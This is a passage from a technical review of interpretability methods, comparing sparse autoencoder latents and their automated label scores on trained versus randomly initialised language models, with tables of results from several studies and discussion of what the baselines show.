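Probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, need the same control. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, used probes for properties such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. The probes were right 94% of the time on the trained language model Pythia-1B and 84% on the same model before training. Most of what a probe can read is therefore present before the network has learned anything.

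### Early comparisons on language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) used random weights as a baseline for an automated interpretability score. The method translates directions in a network's weight matrices into lists of tokens and measures how well the tokens in each list belong together. The baseline applied the same method to matrices whose entries had been shuffled. Most of the real directions scored no higher than those from the shuffled matrices, but a minority scored much higher.

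The baseline also corrected a comparison between two ways of translating directions into tokens. The new method, the tuned lens, scored higher than the older logit lens, but it also scored higher on shuffled matrices, so the raw scores greatly exaggerated the improvement.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the control to an SAE. They trained one SAE with 4,096 latents on a small one-layer transformer, and another on a copy of the transformer in which they had shuffled the entries of every weight matrix. The copy therefore had the same individual weights in different positions.

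They inspected the random network's latents by hand and found many that responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. They could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone provides.

By contrast, the median automated simulation score was higher for the random network than for the trained one when Anthropic's model Claude was both explainer and scorer.

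Bricken and colleagues attribute this to single-token latents. The random network had more of them, and they were purer, often responding to the same token even at their weakest activations. Such latents are trivial to label and predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained network scored higher, and the random network's latents scored about as poorly as ordinary neurons. The overall median was misleadingly higher for the random network because a larger share of its latents were single-token.

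Two other measures did favour the trained network, but both depend partly on a latent's effect on the output. In one, Claude used the label to judge which next tokens the latent makes more likely. Typical accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5, equal to chance, for the random one. A random network could hardly do better, because its shuffled weights leave no sensible connection between what a latent responds to and what it promotes. Human ratings also favoured the trained network, partly because the rating scheme gave points for this connection.

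### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on a much larger scale. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the initial weights. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. These were TopK SAEs, set to keep only the 32 most active latents for each token. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest.

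The researchers compared five variants of each model:

| Variant | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Everything | Nothing |
| Initial weights (step 0) | The architecture and the weights from which training started | Everything learned, including the size that weights reach in training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | The architecture, and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | All other learned structure |
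| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, plus the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions | Everything else the layers learned |
| Noise control | All trained weights after the embeddings | The link between a token and its vector, because each occurrence of a token gets fresh random noise |

For every variant and layer they tested, they trained a new SAE on 100 million tokens of web text and drew 100 latents at random. Llama 3.1 70B labelled these latents and scored the labels by fuzzing, with AUROC as the metric.

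The three random networks scored much closer to the trained network than to the noise control. This held across model sizes and layers, although the gap between the trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. Scores generally fell from early to late layers in the models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, but there was no overall decline in Pythia-1B. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained network's scores dropped in the later layers, where one would most expect it to have learned something complex.

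Scores also rose with model size for every variant except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in a larger dictionary can be more specific and therefore easier to label. The gap may have narrowed partly because high scores leave less room for one. This is inconvenient for safety research because the control fails most clearly on the larger models, which are closer to the ones researchers most want to understand.

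The noise control makes the similarity informative. Without it, the similarity could mean that the scorer rates any label highly or exploits a flaw in the test, such as the number of marked tokens. Because the same pipeline scored poorly on noise, such flaws cannot explain the random networks' scores. Those networks give a token the same vector each time it occurs, and that consistency seems to be enough for many latents to get a usable label.

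Some of these labels are reasonable. In the largest model, re-randomised except for its trained embeddings, the strongest examples for one latent in layer 12 all contained the word "small". The explainer described the latent as responding to adjectives of size or to things described by their size. Other labels are poor. With random embeddings, a latent in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as responding to nouns for those who possess or have authority over something.

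Heap and colleagues checked whether their SAE settings had caused the result. They varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents on Pythia-160M, and trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text. The pattern stayed the same. On Pythia-1B they also tried a deliberately inadequate SAE, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. It was much worse at reconstructing activations, yet its labels scored about as well as those of the full-sized SAEs. The average label score therefore did not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, or trained networks from random ones.

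The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs might offer limited insight into what a network computes. The ICLR 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead states that SAEs may well capture more in trained networks and that average label scores fail to show it. The evidence supports this narrower claim better. The latents of trained networks looked more complex, especially in later layers, and the average score could not reflect that.

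The study also used only one model family, one text collection and one explainer. A better explainer might help the trained network more, because that network's complex latents leave more to describe. Averages over 100 latents per SAE would miss a small difference.

### Comparisons that favour trained networks

SAEBench repeated part of the experiment on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. It trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the trained model and on the same model with its initial weights, then applied five tests.

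| Test | What it measures | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Automated labels | Whether a label predicts which passages activate the latent | Trained, slightly |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents suffice to detect a given concept | Trained, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing some latents makes a classifier ignore an irrelevant trait such as gender | Trained, clearly |
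| Reconstruction (KL divergence score) | How well the SAE preserves the model's predictions | Trained, clearly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category | Random |

The team notes that it scored labels by detection, whereas Heap and colleagues used fuzzing, and that this may partly explain why only the team's scores favoured the trained network. But the later version of Heap and colleagues' paper includes detection scores for every model size, and these were also similar for trained and random networks. A more likely explanation may be that the SAEBench scores covered 1,000 latents per SAE, enough to reveal a smaller difference.

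The SAEBench scale also makes differences look small. Each latent's test contains ten random passages and four chosen for their activation, and the score is the share of correct verdicts. If the random passages are all inactive, as is usual for a rare latent, a scorer that rejected every passage would get 10 out of 14, or 71%, so useful labels would all score between 71% and 100%.

Sparse probing shows a clearer gap between trained and random networks than automated labelling does, because it tests whether the SAE has a latent for a concept that people chose in advance, such as a profession. On this test, the random network's SAEs did about as well as, or worse than, single numbers read directly from the residual stream. Automated labelling starts from the latent and scores how well a label describes it, so a latent for the word "trainers" gets a high score if its label mentions trainers,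 even if nobody would have looked for that concept.

Targeted probe perturbation results need more careful interpretation. If removing the latents most relevant to "dentist" lowers the accuracy of the dentist classifier by 20 points and that of the other classifiers by 2, the score is 0.18. The SAEBench team warns against comparing these scores across networks, because classifiers on the random network start from a much lower accuracy. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not explain why the random network scores higher, since a classifier that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose. The random network's classifiers may rely on a few telltale words, each with its own latent, while the trained network spreads the same information over many latents.

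The widest gaps come from board games, where researchers know which facts a good model should represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied small language models that had learned chess or Othello only from lists of moves. They trained SAEs on these models and on copies with random weights, then scored the SAEs in two ways. For coverage, they found the latent that best matched each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1-scores. For board reconstruction, they used only latents that predicted a fact with at least 95% precision and measured how much of the position those latents recovered together.

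| Network | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Here the SAE's performance depends on whether the network has been trained. The moves do not list each piece's position, so a network has to work it out, and a random network does not. None of these scores involves a written label, so the result shows that SAEs can find learned structure, but not that automated label scores would detect it.

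The advantage also varied by fact. The next table gives F1-scores in chess for probes and for reconstruction from SAE latents.

| Fact about the position | Probe, trained | Probe, random | SAE, trained | SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
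| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The random network did well on castling and queens because both can be inferred almost directly from the transcript. Castling has its own symbol in the notation, and a queen is more likely to have been captured as the game goes on. To avoid the same problem when measuring piece positions, the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares. The first layer of the trained chess model contains very little information about the board, and an SAE on that layer scored 0.01 under this rule. It scored 0.52 when they counted the starting squares, because most pieces have not moved early in a game.

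It is also easier to get a high score for coverage than for reconstruction. When the fact tested was whether the player can give check, coverage was 0.54 for the trained network and 0.52 for the random one, while reconstruction was 0.27 and 0.03. A latent that is always active carries no information about the position, but if a fact is true in a share p of positions, that latent gets an F1-score of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.52 for a fact that is true 35% of the time.

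*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found a similar split between measures in a vision study, although it randomised the SAE instead of the network. Using CLIP, a model that links images to text, and two collections of annotated photographs, it compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching latents to the human annotations dropped sharply in both negative controls. Among the measures tested, only these scores and TAPAScore clearly separated the trained SAEs from both controls. Measures of how uniform each latent's images are did not.

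### Choosing how to randomise

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, separates controls that remove the network's training from those that keep the trained network and freeze parts of the SAE. Only the first kind can test whether the network learned something, and which control of that kind is right depends on the claim being tested.

Initial weights are the natural choice for testing whether training as a whole made a difference, because training starts from them. But training also changes the size of the weights, which changes the size of the activations and how much each layer contributes, so a difference in scores could come from size alone. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, the re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more closely than the network with its initial weights did on several measures, particularly the total activation of the SAE's latents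 in larger models.

Drawing new weights with the same mean and variance reduces this problem but does not reproduce extreme values. For example, a matrix with entries 0, 0, 0 and 10 has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4.3. Most draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would fall between −2 and 7. Shuffling the entries, as Bricken and colleagues did, would always keep the three zeros and the ten. Shuffling is therefore safer when a few very large weights might affect the activations.

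The choice of whether to randomise the embeddings matters most for claims about a particular layer. Trained embeddings already place related words near one another, so a network with random embeddings may score worse for that reason alone. To argue that the middle layers learned a concept, a researcher should keep the trained embeddings in the random network and show that the fully trained network still does better. The embeddings should also be random if the claim is that the network as a whole learned the concept.

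The cascade used in saliency research randomises layers from the output downwards. For labels that describe what activates a component, randomisation has to start at or below the component's own layer, because the component's activations depend only on the embeddings and the layers up to that point. With a cascade from the output, an SAE at layer 8 and all its label scores would not change until the cascade reached layer 8.

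The test material matters as much as the weights. Yona and Greenfeld had to build images on which trained and random networks should respond differently, and the chess study had to leave out the starting squares. Label scores should likewise be compared on latents that a single word cannot explain, as Bricken and colleagues did when they separated out the single-token latents. Researchers should also repeat the randomisation with several seeds to measure how much the scores vary between random networks.

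## Why labels score well on random networks

A network's activations still depend on its input when its weights are random. Every occurrence of "papers" enters the network as the same vector, and fixed random layers process that vector in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active on "papers", and a label that names the word will predict the latent's activations well. More generally, Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already in their input, or may create more of it. It is also possible that trained networks get better labels but the scores do not reflect the difference.

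### Latents for single words

A token's own vector stays in the residual stream at every depth, because layers only add to it. Attention mixes in information from other tokens, but random attention weights don't tend to select the tokens that matter for meaning.

The latents that Heap and colleagues print for Pythia-6.9B show this effect. For one latent from the model with its initial weights, "papers" was the active word in all three of the strongest examples, which concerned abrasive papers, student essays and vehicle documents. The latent evidently responded to the word rather than to any one meaning. Other latents from random networks responded to "Fest", "tasks" or the fragment "lat".

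The earlier comparisons support this explanation. Labels scored poorly in the noise control, and labels for Anthropic's trained network scored higher than those for the random network once the researchers excluded single-token latents.

Single-token latents may also explain why scores rose with model size. Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is larger than the smallest model's dictionary of latents but far smaller than the largest model's. Dooms and Wilhelm found in *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) that fewer tokens activate each latent in larger SAEs. But the deliberately inadequate SAE on Pythia-1B had only 4,096 latents, and its labels scored about as well, perhaps because a few thousand common tokens make up most of any text.

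This account is harder to reconcile with how SAEs vary across random seeds. If every token had its own direction, SAEs trained from different seeds should find the same directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They counted a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with its own. About half of the latents were stable in the trained network. Far fewer were stable in a randomly initialised GPT-2, even though labels could still get high detection scores.

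The size of the dictionary may be the reason. These SAEs had 16,384 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and they used 64 latents at a time. They could not give each token its own latent, so each SAE may have grouped the tokens in its own arbitrary way. A latent for a group of tokens could still have a single word in its strongest examples, and its label would then look accurate. If so, the token explanation still holds, but some labels describe groupings that another training run would not reproduce.

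### Sparse structure survives a random layer

Heap and colleagues' first general explanation rests on a short derivation. Suppose that an activation vector x is a combination of a few features plus some noise:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the feature directions. The vector z records how strongly each feature is present, and most of its entries are zero or close to it. The noise ε is Gaussian with covariance Σ. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives:

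Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The feature directions are now the columns of WD, and the noise has covariance WΣWᵀ. But z is unchanged, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input.

For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only the second is present, with strength 2, so x = (0, 2). If the rows of W are (1, 2) and (3, −1), W sends the second direction to (2, −1), and the output is twice that, (4, −2). The output still contains one feature with strength 2, but in a new direction. An SAE trained on the outputs could therefore find the same features in new directions, provided that W does not send different features to nearly the same direction.

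Single-token latents are the simplest case of this. Let z have one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else, and let the columns of D be the token vectors. Then x = Dz holds exactly, whether the token vectors are trained or random. The noise control has no fixed D, so the layers have no such structure to preserve.

Trained embeddings contain more than word identity, because related words have similar vectors. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, in four language models. They could separate the words for nearly every concept from the rest of the vocabulary using only the signs of the numbers in the embedding matrix, without running the network. A random network that keeps its trained embeddings therefore starts with a lot of learned structure, but this cannot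 be the main reason for the high label scores, because networks with random embeddings also scored close to the trained ones.

The derivation covers only a single matrix multiplication. A transformer's layers also contain nonlinear functions, and attention adds vectors from different tokens. If three tokens have one active feature each, the sum of their vectors can have three, so attention may make the activations less sparse.

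### Random layers may add sparsity

Heap and colleagues first plotted a small example to see what a nonlinear network does to data. They generated 10,000 points from three sparse features in two dimensions, and the points clustered along a few arms. After the points passed through a small random network, the arms remained and fewer points lay between them, so the network seemed to have made the data sparser.

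They then ran a larger experiment on vectors of 256 numbers, built from 512 known features with about five active at a time. They passed these vectors through a two-layer network with random weights. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs separately, with a range of sparsity penalties.

With a suitable penalty, the SAEs recovered the known features of the structured inputs almost perfectly. The outputs have no known features to compare against, so Heap and colleagues measured how much of the variance an SAE could explain at a given sparsity. By this measure, the SAEs did much better on structured inputs than on noise, but only slightly better on the outputs from structured inputs than on the outputs from noise. The outputs of a random network therefore appear fairly sparse whatever the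 input.

The next experiment used real word vectors from GloVe, a set of embeddings that predates transformers. SAEs again did better on the word vectors than on matching Gaussian noise, but by a smaller margin than on the toy data. Both the word vectors and the noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues used one random seed here and ten for the toy data.

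Explained variance at a given sparsity is an indirect measure of whether data contains distinct features. A random network stretches some directions more than others, which concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions and may make the data easier for an SAE to reconstruct even if it has no distinct features. The GloVe and toy networks also had only two layers and no attention.

Sparsity alone cannot produce a high label score, because the scorer predicts activations from text. If the activations are unrelated to the text, as in the noise control, no label can help the scorer predict them, however sparse they are. Added sparsity could help explain why SAEs reconstruct the activations of random networks well, but good labels also require a consistent link between tokens and activations. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added structure matters more in real transformers.

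### Differences that the score can hide

Detection and fuzzing scores barely fall when a label is too broad, and several labels in Heap and colleagues' sample are much too broad. For example, the explainer labelled the latent for "trainers" as responding to people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations, and the latent for "lat" as responding to nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts".

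A small calculation shows how this could hide a real difference. Suppose that a random network's latent is active only on "small" and has the label "adjectives of size". In fuzzing, the scorer accepts every correct example. It also accepts a false example when the marked token happens to be another adjective of size, which might occur once in 200 examples. The balanced accuracy is:

½ × (1 + 0.995) = 0.9975

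Now suppose that a trained network's latent responds to expressions of doubt, and that its label covers 70% of them without ever fitting a false example. The balanced accuracy is:

½ × (0.7 + 1) = 0.85

The metric barely penalises the first label for covering many words that do not activate its latent, but it heavily penalises the second for leaving out some of its latent's activity. Complex latents are harder to describe completely, so the metric may favour random networks, besides failing to penalise their vague labels.

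This can explain only part of the similarity. A scorer that takes the label for "lat" literally should accept a large share of false examples, which would lower the score. A stricter metric would not help with the best labels, because "the word 'small'" describes the latent for "small" exactly and would get full marks on any measure of accuracy. The problem also arises outside fuzzing and detection, since Anthropic's comparison used simulation. Distinguishing trained networks from random ones requires measuring how complex a latent is as well as how well its label predicts it.

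### Token-distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues' measure of complexity is the entropy of a latent's activity over the vocabulary. They take the latent's strongest examples and calculate pₜ, the share of the total activation that falls on each token t. The entropy is:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that is active on only one token has p = 1 for that token, and its entropy is 0 bits. If the activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, each has a share of 1/8, and the entropy is:

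−8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits

If one of the eight tokens accounts for 90% of the activation and the other seven share the rest, the entropy is only about 0.75 bits.

In trained networks, the average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise. It was high at every layer in the noise control, where nothing would tie a latent to particular tokens, so high entropy alone is not evidence of abstraction.

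The combination of entropy and label score is more informative. For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues plotted the two against each other for every latent they had labelled:

| Network | Entropy | Relation to label scores |
|---|---|---|
| Noise control | High throughout | Low scores, no clear relation |
| Random | Mostly low | The more tokens a latent responds to, the lower its score |
| Trained | Wider range | A weaker relation, and some latents have both high entropy and high scores |

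The latents with high entropy and high scores are the study's best evidence that training made a difference. They respond to many different tokens, and a short description still predicts when they are active. Averaging the label scores gives these latents no more weight than a latent for the word "tasks".

Token entropy is still a crude measure of abstraction, and Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. A latent that activates on eight spellings of one word could have an entropy of 3 bits. A latent that activates on "bank" only when it means the side of a river would have an entropy of 0, although recognising that meaning requires context.

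### Whether the labels are empty

The random-network result started an argument about SAEs in general. The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper suggested that many latents reflect the statistics of the text and the network's architecture. Some readers compared it to the fMRI study that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

Defenders replied in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter argued that the scores were similar because single-token latents are the easiest to label, and noted that the examples printed for the random network were all of this kind. Another was confident that latents from random networks would prove much worse on inspection. A third argument was that SAEs on trained networks find latents for a token's position in the text, which no random network would have. This seems doubtful for networks like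 GPT-2, which add a fixed vector for each position. Those vectors are just as consistent when random, so an SAE could find them too.

The comparison with the salmon is also imperfect, because a random network's latent for "papers" does respond to "papers", so its label is true. The critics can still be right that such a label is worth little. It follows from each token having a fixed vector, even in an untrained network, so it provides no evidence of anything the network learned.

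A latent that does not depend on training may still matter to a trained network, whose predictions depend heavily on the current word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that setting single-token latents to zero had a significant effect in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these latents were in the first layer, closest to the embeddings.

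A few printed examples are weak evidence that trained networks have richer latents. The three that Heap and colleagues show for the trained Pythia-6.9B are a latent for "security", one for "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development", and one with a vague label about punctuation and grammar. Only the second looks clearly richer than the random network's latents. The entropy results and the board-game experiments support the defenders' view much better.

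*Tokenized SAEs* offers a way to remove single-token latents by adding a lookup table with a vector for each token, so that the latents no longer have to reconstruct the token. In a blind comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2, the remaining latents were noticeably more complex than those of ordinary SAEs and about as consistent. Training such an SAE on a random network would be a good test of the token explanation. If the explanation is correct, few latents with good labels should remain.

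*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a broader criticism. It argues that methods like SAEs are likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, and that these may differ from the features the model uses in its computations. On this view, even a latent that appears only after training may not be a unit that the network uses, and comparing trained and random networks cannot show whether it is.

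Heap and colleagues do not go that far, and the later version of their paper limits its criticism to average label scores.

### Newer measures of abstractness

Latents in trained networks can also be closely tied to particular words, even those researchers selected for something more abstract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. Among the top-ranked candidates for reasoning latents, between 30% and 78% had more than half of their activation on those tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

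Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how much of the preceding text a latent depends on. For each position t in the text, they calculate how strongly a small change to the token's vector xₜ would change the latent's activation a:

Jₜ = ‖∂a/∂xₜ‖²

They divide each Jₜ by the total so that the values add up to 1, then take the entropy of the result, which they call nonlocality. It is 0 if only one position matters, 3 bits if eight positions matter equally, and at most 7 bits for the 128-token passages they used. Unlike token entropy, it can show that a latent for river banks depends on context.

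In layer 12 of the small model Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the name "Robert" was near the bottom of the nonlocality scale, and one for expressions of uncertainty was at 5 bits. To test the measure, Lin and colleagues inserted the words that most activated a latent into unrelated passages. If this was enough to activate the latent, they classed it as token-driven. When they compared a token-driven latent with a context-dependent one, the context-dependent latent had higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time. Nonlocality predicted less well whether a latent stayed active when a passage was paraphrased, with a rank correlation of 0.27.

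Labels predicted nonlocality poorly. Latents with nearly identical labels were spread across most of the scale. Lin and colleagues give the example of two latents that could both have a label about beauty, one active on the word itself and the other on descriptions of beautiful scenes.

The distinction matters for safety work. Lin and colleagues examined 25 latents that an existing method selects for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. 21 of them had a nonlocality of zero because they were active almost only on the first token of a prompt. These latents marked a position in the text rather than recognising harmful intent, yet steering the model with them accounted for most of the improvement in its defences.

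In several model families, the nonlocality of latents rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. This pattern does not by itself show that training produced the more abstract latents, because the nonlocality of the residual stream as a whole followed a similar curve. Attention also passes information between positions in a random network, so nonlocality might rise with depth there too. Measuring it in a random network with the same architecture would provide the baseline.

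## Comparison with random directions in a trained network

Components of a trained network may get better labels than those of a random network even if the SAE does not improve them, because arbitrary directions in the trained network might get equally good labels. To test this, researchers keep the trained network and replace the SAE with randomly chosen directions.

### Rotations and random directions

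In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this control on AlexNet, an image classifier. Their images were annotated with 1,197 visual concepts. For each of the 256 units in one layer, they took the image regions where the unit was most active and calculated their intersection over union (IoU) with the regions that showed each concept. A unit counted as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU was above 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

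They then rotated the layer at random. A rotation Q turns the activations x into Qx, so each new unit is a random mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it (QᵀQx = x) and the network then classifies exactly as before. However, the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports a significant drop in a second network too. Individual units in these networks were therefore more interpretable than random combinations of units, although earlier research had found no such difference.

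The BERT experiment described earlier had the opposite result. People found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that the patterns were about equally strong, fitting an average of 6.8 of the ten top sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

One likely reason for the difference is that AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit separately, which gives single units a role that mixtures of units don't have. There is much less reason to expect single dimensions of a transformer's residual stream to have such a role, and Cunningham and colleagues found that those in a Pythia model were no easier to label than random directions. The measures also differed. AlexNet units were scored by IoU, while the BERT comparison in effect measured recall, since people saw only the top sentences.

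Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAE latents with random directions, principal components and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which makes activations as far from a bell curve as possible. The SAE's labels scored much higher in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA's, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage over the alternatives. The SAE may have worked less well there, or later latents may be more complex or easier to describe by their effect on the output.

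This comparison was slightly unfair, because an SAE latent is active only when its input exceeds a threshold, while a principal component is active for every value on one side of zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated it with principal components and ICA, letting only as many directions be active at a time as in the SAE. This removed only a small part of the SAE's lead.

They did not report the same correction for random directions, but an SAE with no training at all provides it. Paulo and colleagues gave such an SAE 131,072 random directions and kept the 50 most active for each token. These were the median label scores for Gemma 2 9B:

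| Components and labels | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On fuzzing, three quarters of the untrained SAE's labels scored 0.60 or less, while three quarters of the trained SAE's scored 0.67 or more. So in this pipeline, arbitrary directions in a trained network did not get decent labels.

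### SAEs with one part held random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about SAEs. They ran an experiment on synthetic data and also built three baselines, each of which keeps one part of the SAE random, or nearly random, while the rest trains normally.

| Baseline | Encoder | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
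| Frozen Decoder | Learns freely | Stay at their random starting values |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Learns freely | Must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values |
| Frozen Encoder | Stays at its random starting values | Learn freely |

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs used two common architectures, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, with an average of 160 active latents per token. A third architecture, TopK, gave similar results on one layer.

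The scoring used a sample of 200 latents per SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 of a latent's top passages, and a separate copy of the model used the label to classify 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. At most 1% of latents in any variant were too inactive to include, so the exclusions cannot have affected the comparison much.

The other tests did not use labels:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the network's activations that the SAE reconstructs.
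- Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the property from that latent. Guessing scores 0.5. A second version uses the best five latents.
- Causal editing replaces some latents for one word with those for another. If the researcher swaps in values from "Tokyo", the network should complete "Paris is in" with "Japan", while still completing "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the others.

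According to the abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The next table gives averages over three random seeds for the BatchTopK SAEs, with each baseline initialised as in Korznikov and colleagues' main experiments.

| Layer and SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
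|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma, layer 12** | | | | |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| **Gemma, layer 19** | | | | |
| Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
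| Frozen Encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| **Llama, layer 16** | | | | |
| Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

The figures in the abstract come from different baselines, and no single baseline came close to full training on every test. The 0.69 for probing is from the Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.554 on causal editing. The 0.73 for causal editing is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.659 on probing.

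Some of the gaps are also larger than they look. At layer 12, the Frozen Decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the fully trained SAE does. At layer 19, a classifier using five latents from the fully trained SAE is wrong 10% of the time, compared with about 18% for one using latents from the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen variants. They started the Frozen Decoder and the Frozen Encoder in two ways, with directions drawn evenly from the whole space or drawn to imitate the variation in the network's real activations. The Soft-Frozen Decoder brought the total to five variants. They compared each variant with full training for two architectures at three layers, making 30 comparisons per test.

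| Test | Fully trained SAE has the higher average | Difference is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Causal editing | 28 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

With only three seeds per variant, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the 19 non-significant comparisons do not show that the SAEs were equally good. Ten of the 19 involve the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the least random of the baselines. The Frozen Encoder was significantly worse in 11 of its 12 comparisons on probing and 10 of 12 on causal editing. These tests did not include the label scores.

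An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it fails to alter the intended fact but preserves all the others. One Frozen Decoder on Llama seems to have collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on that layer and on layer 19 of Gemma. The test can barely distinguish any SAE from a useless one on those two layers, so a small gap between frozen and fully trained SAEs is weak evidence that they match. The fully trained SAEs scored further above 0.5 on layer 12 of Gemma, where only the Soft-Frozen Decoder kept up with them.

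### Labels depend on the encoder

A label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The decoder direction matters only when an active latent adds it to the reconstruction. The Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder therefore do not test labels for random components, because the encoder can still learn what each latent responds to. On Gemma, that encoder has about 170 million trainable weights.

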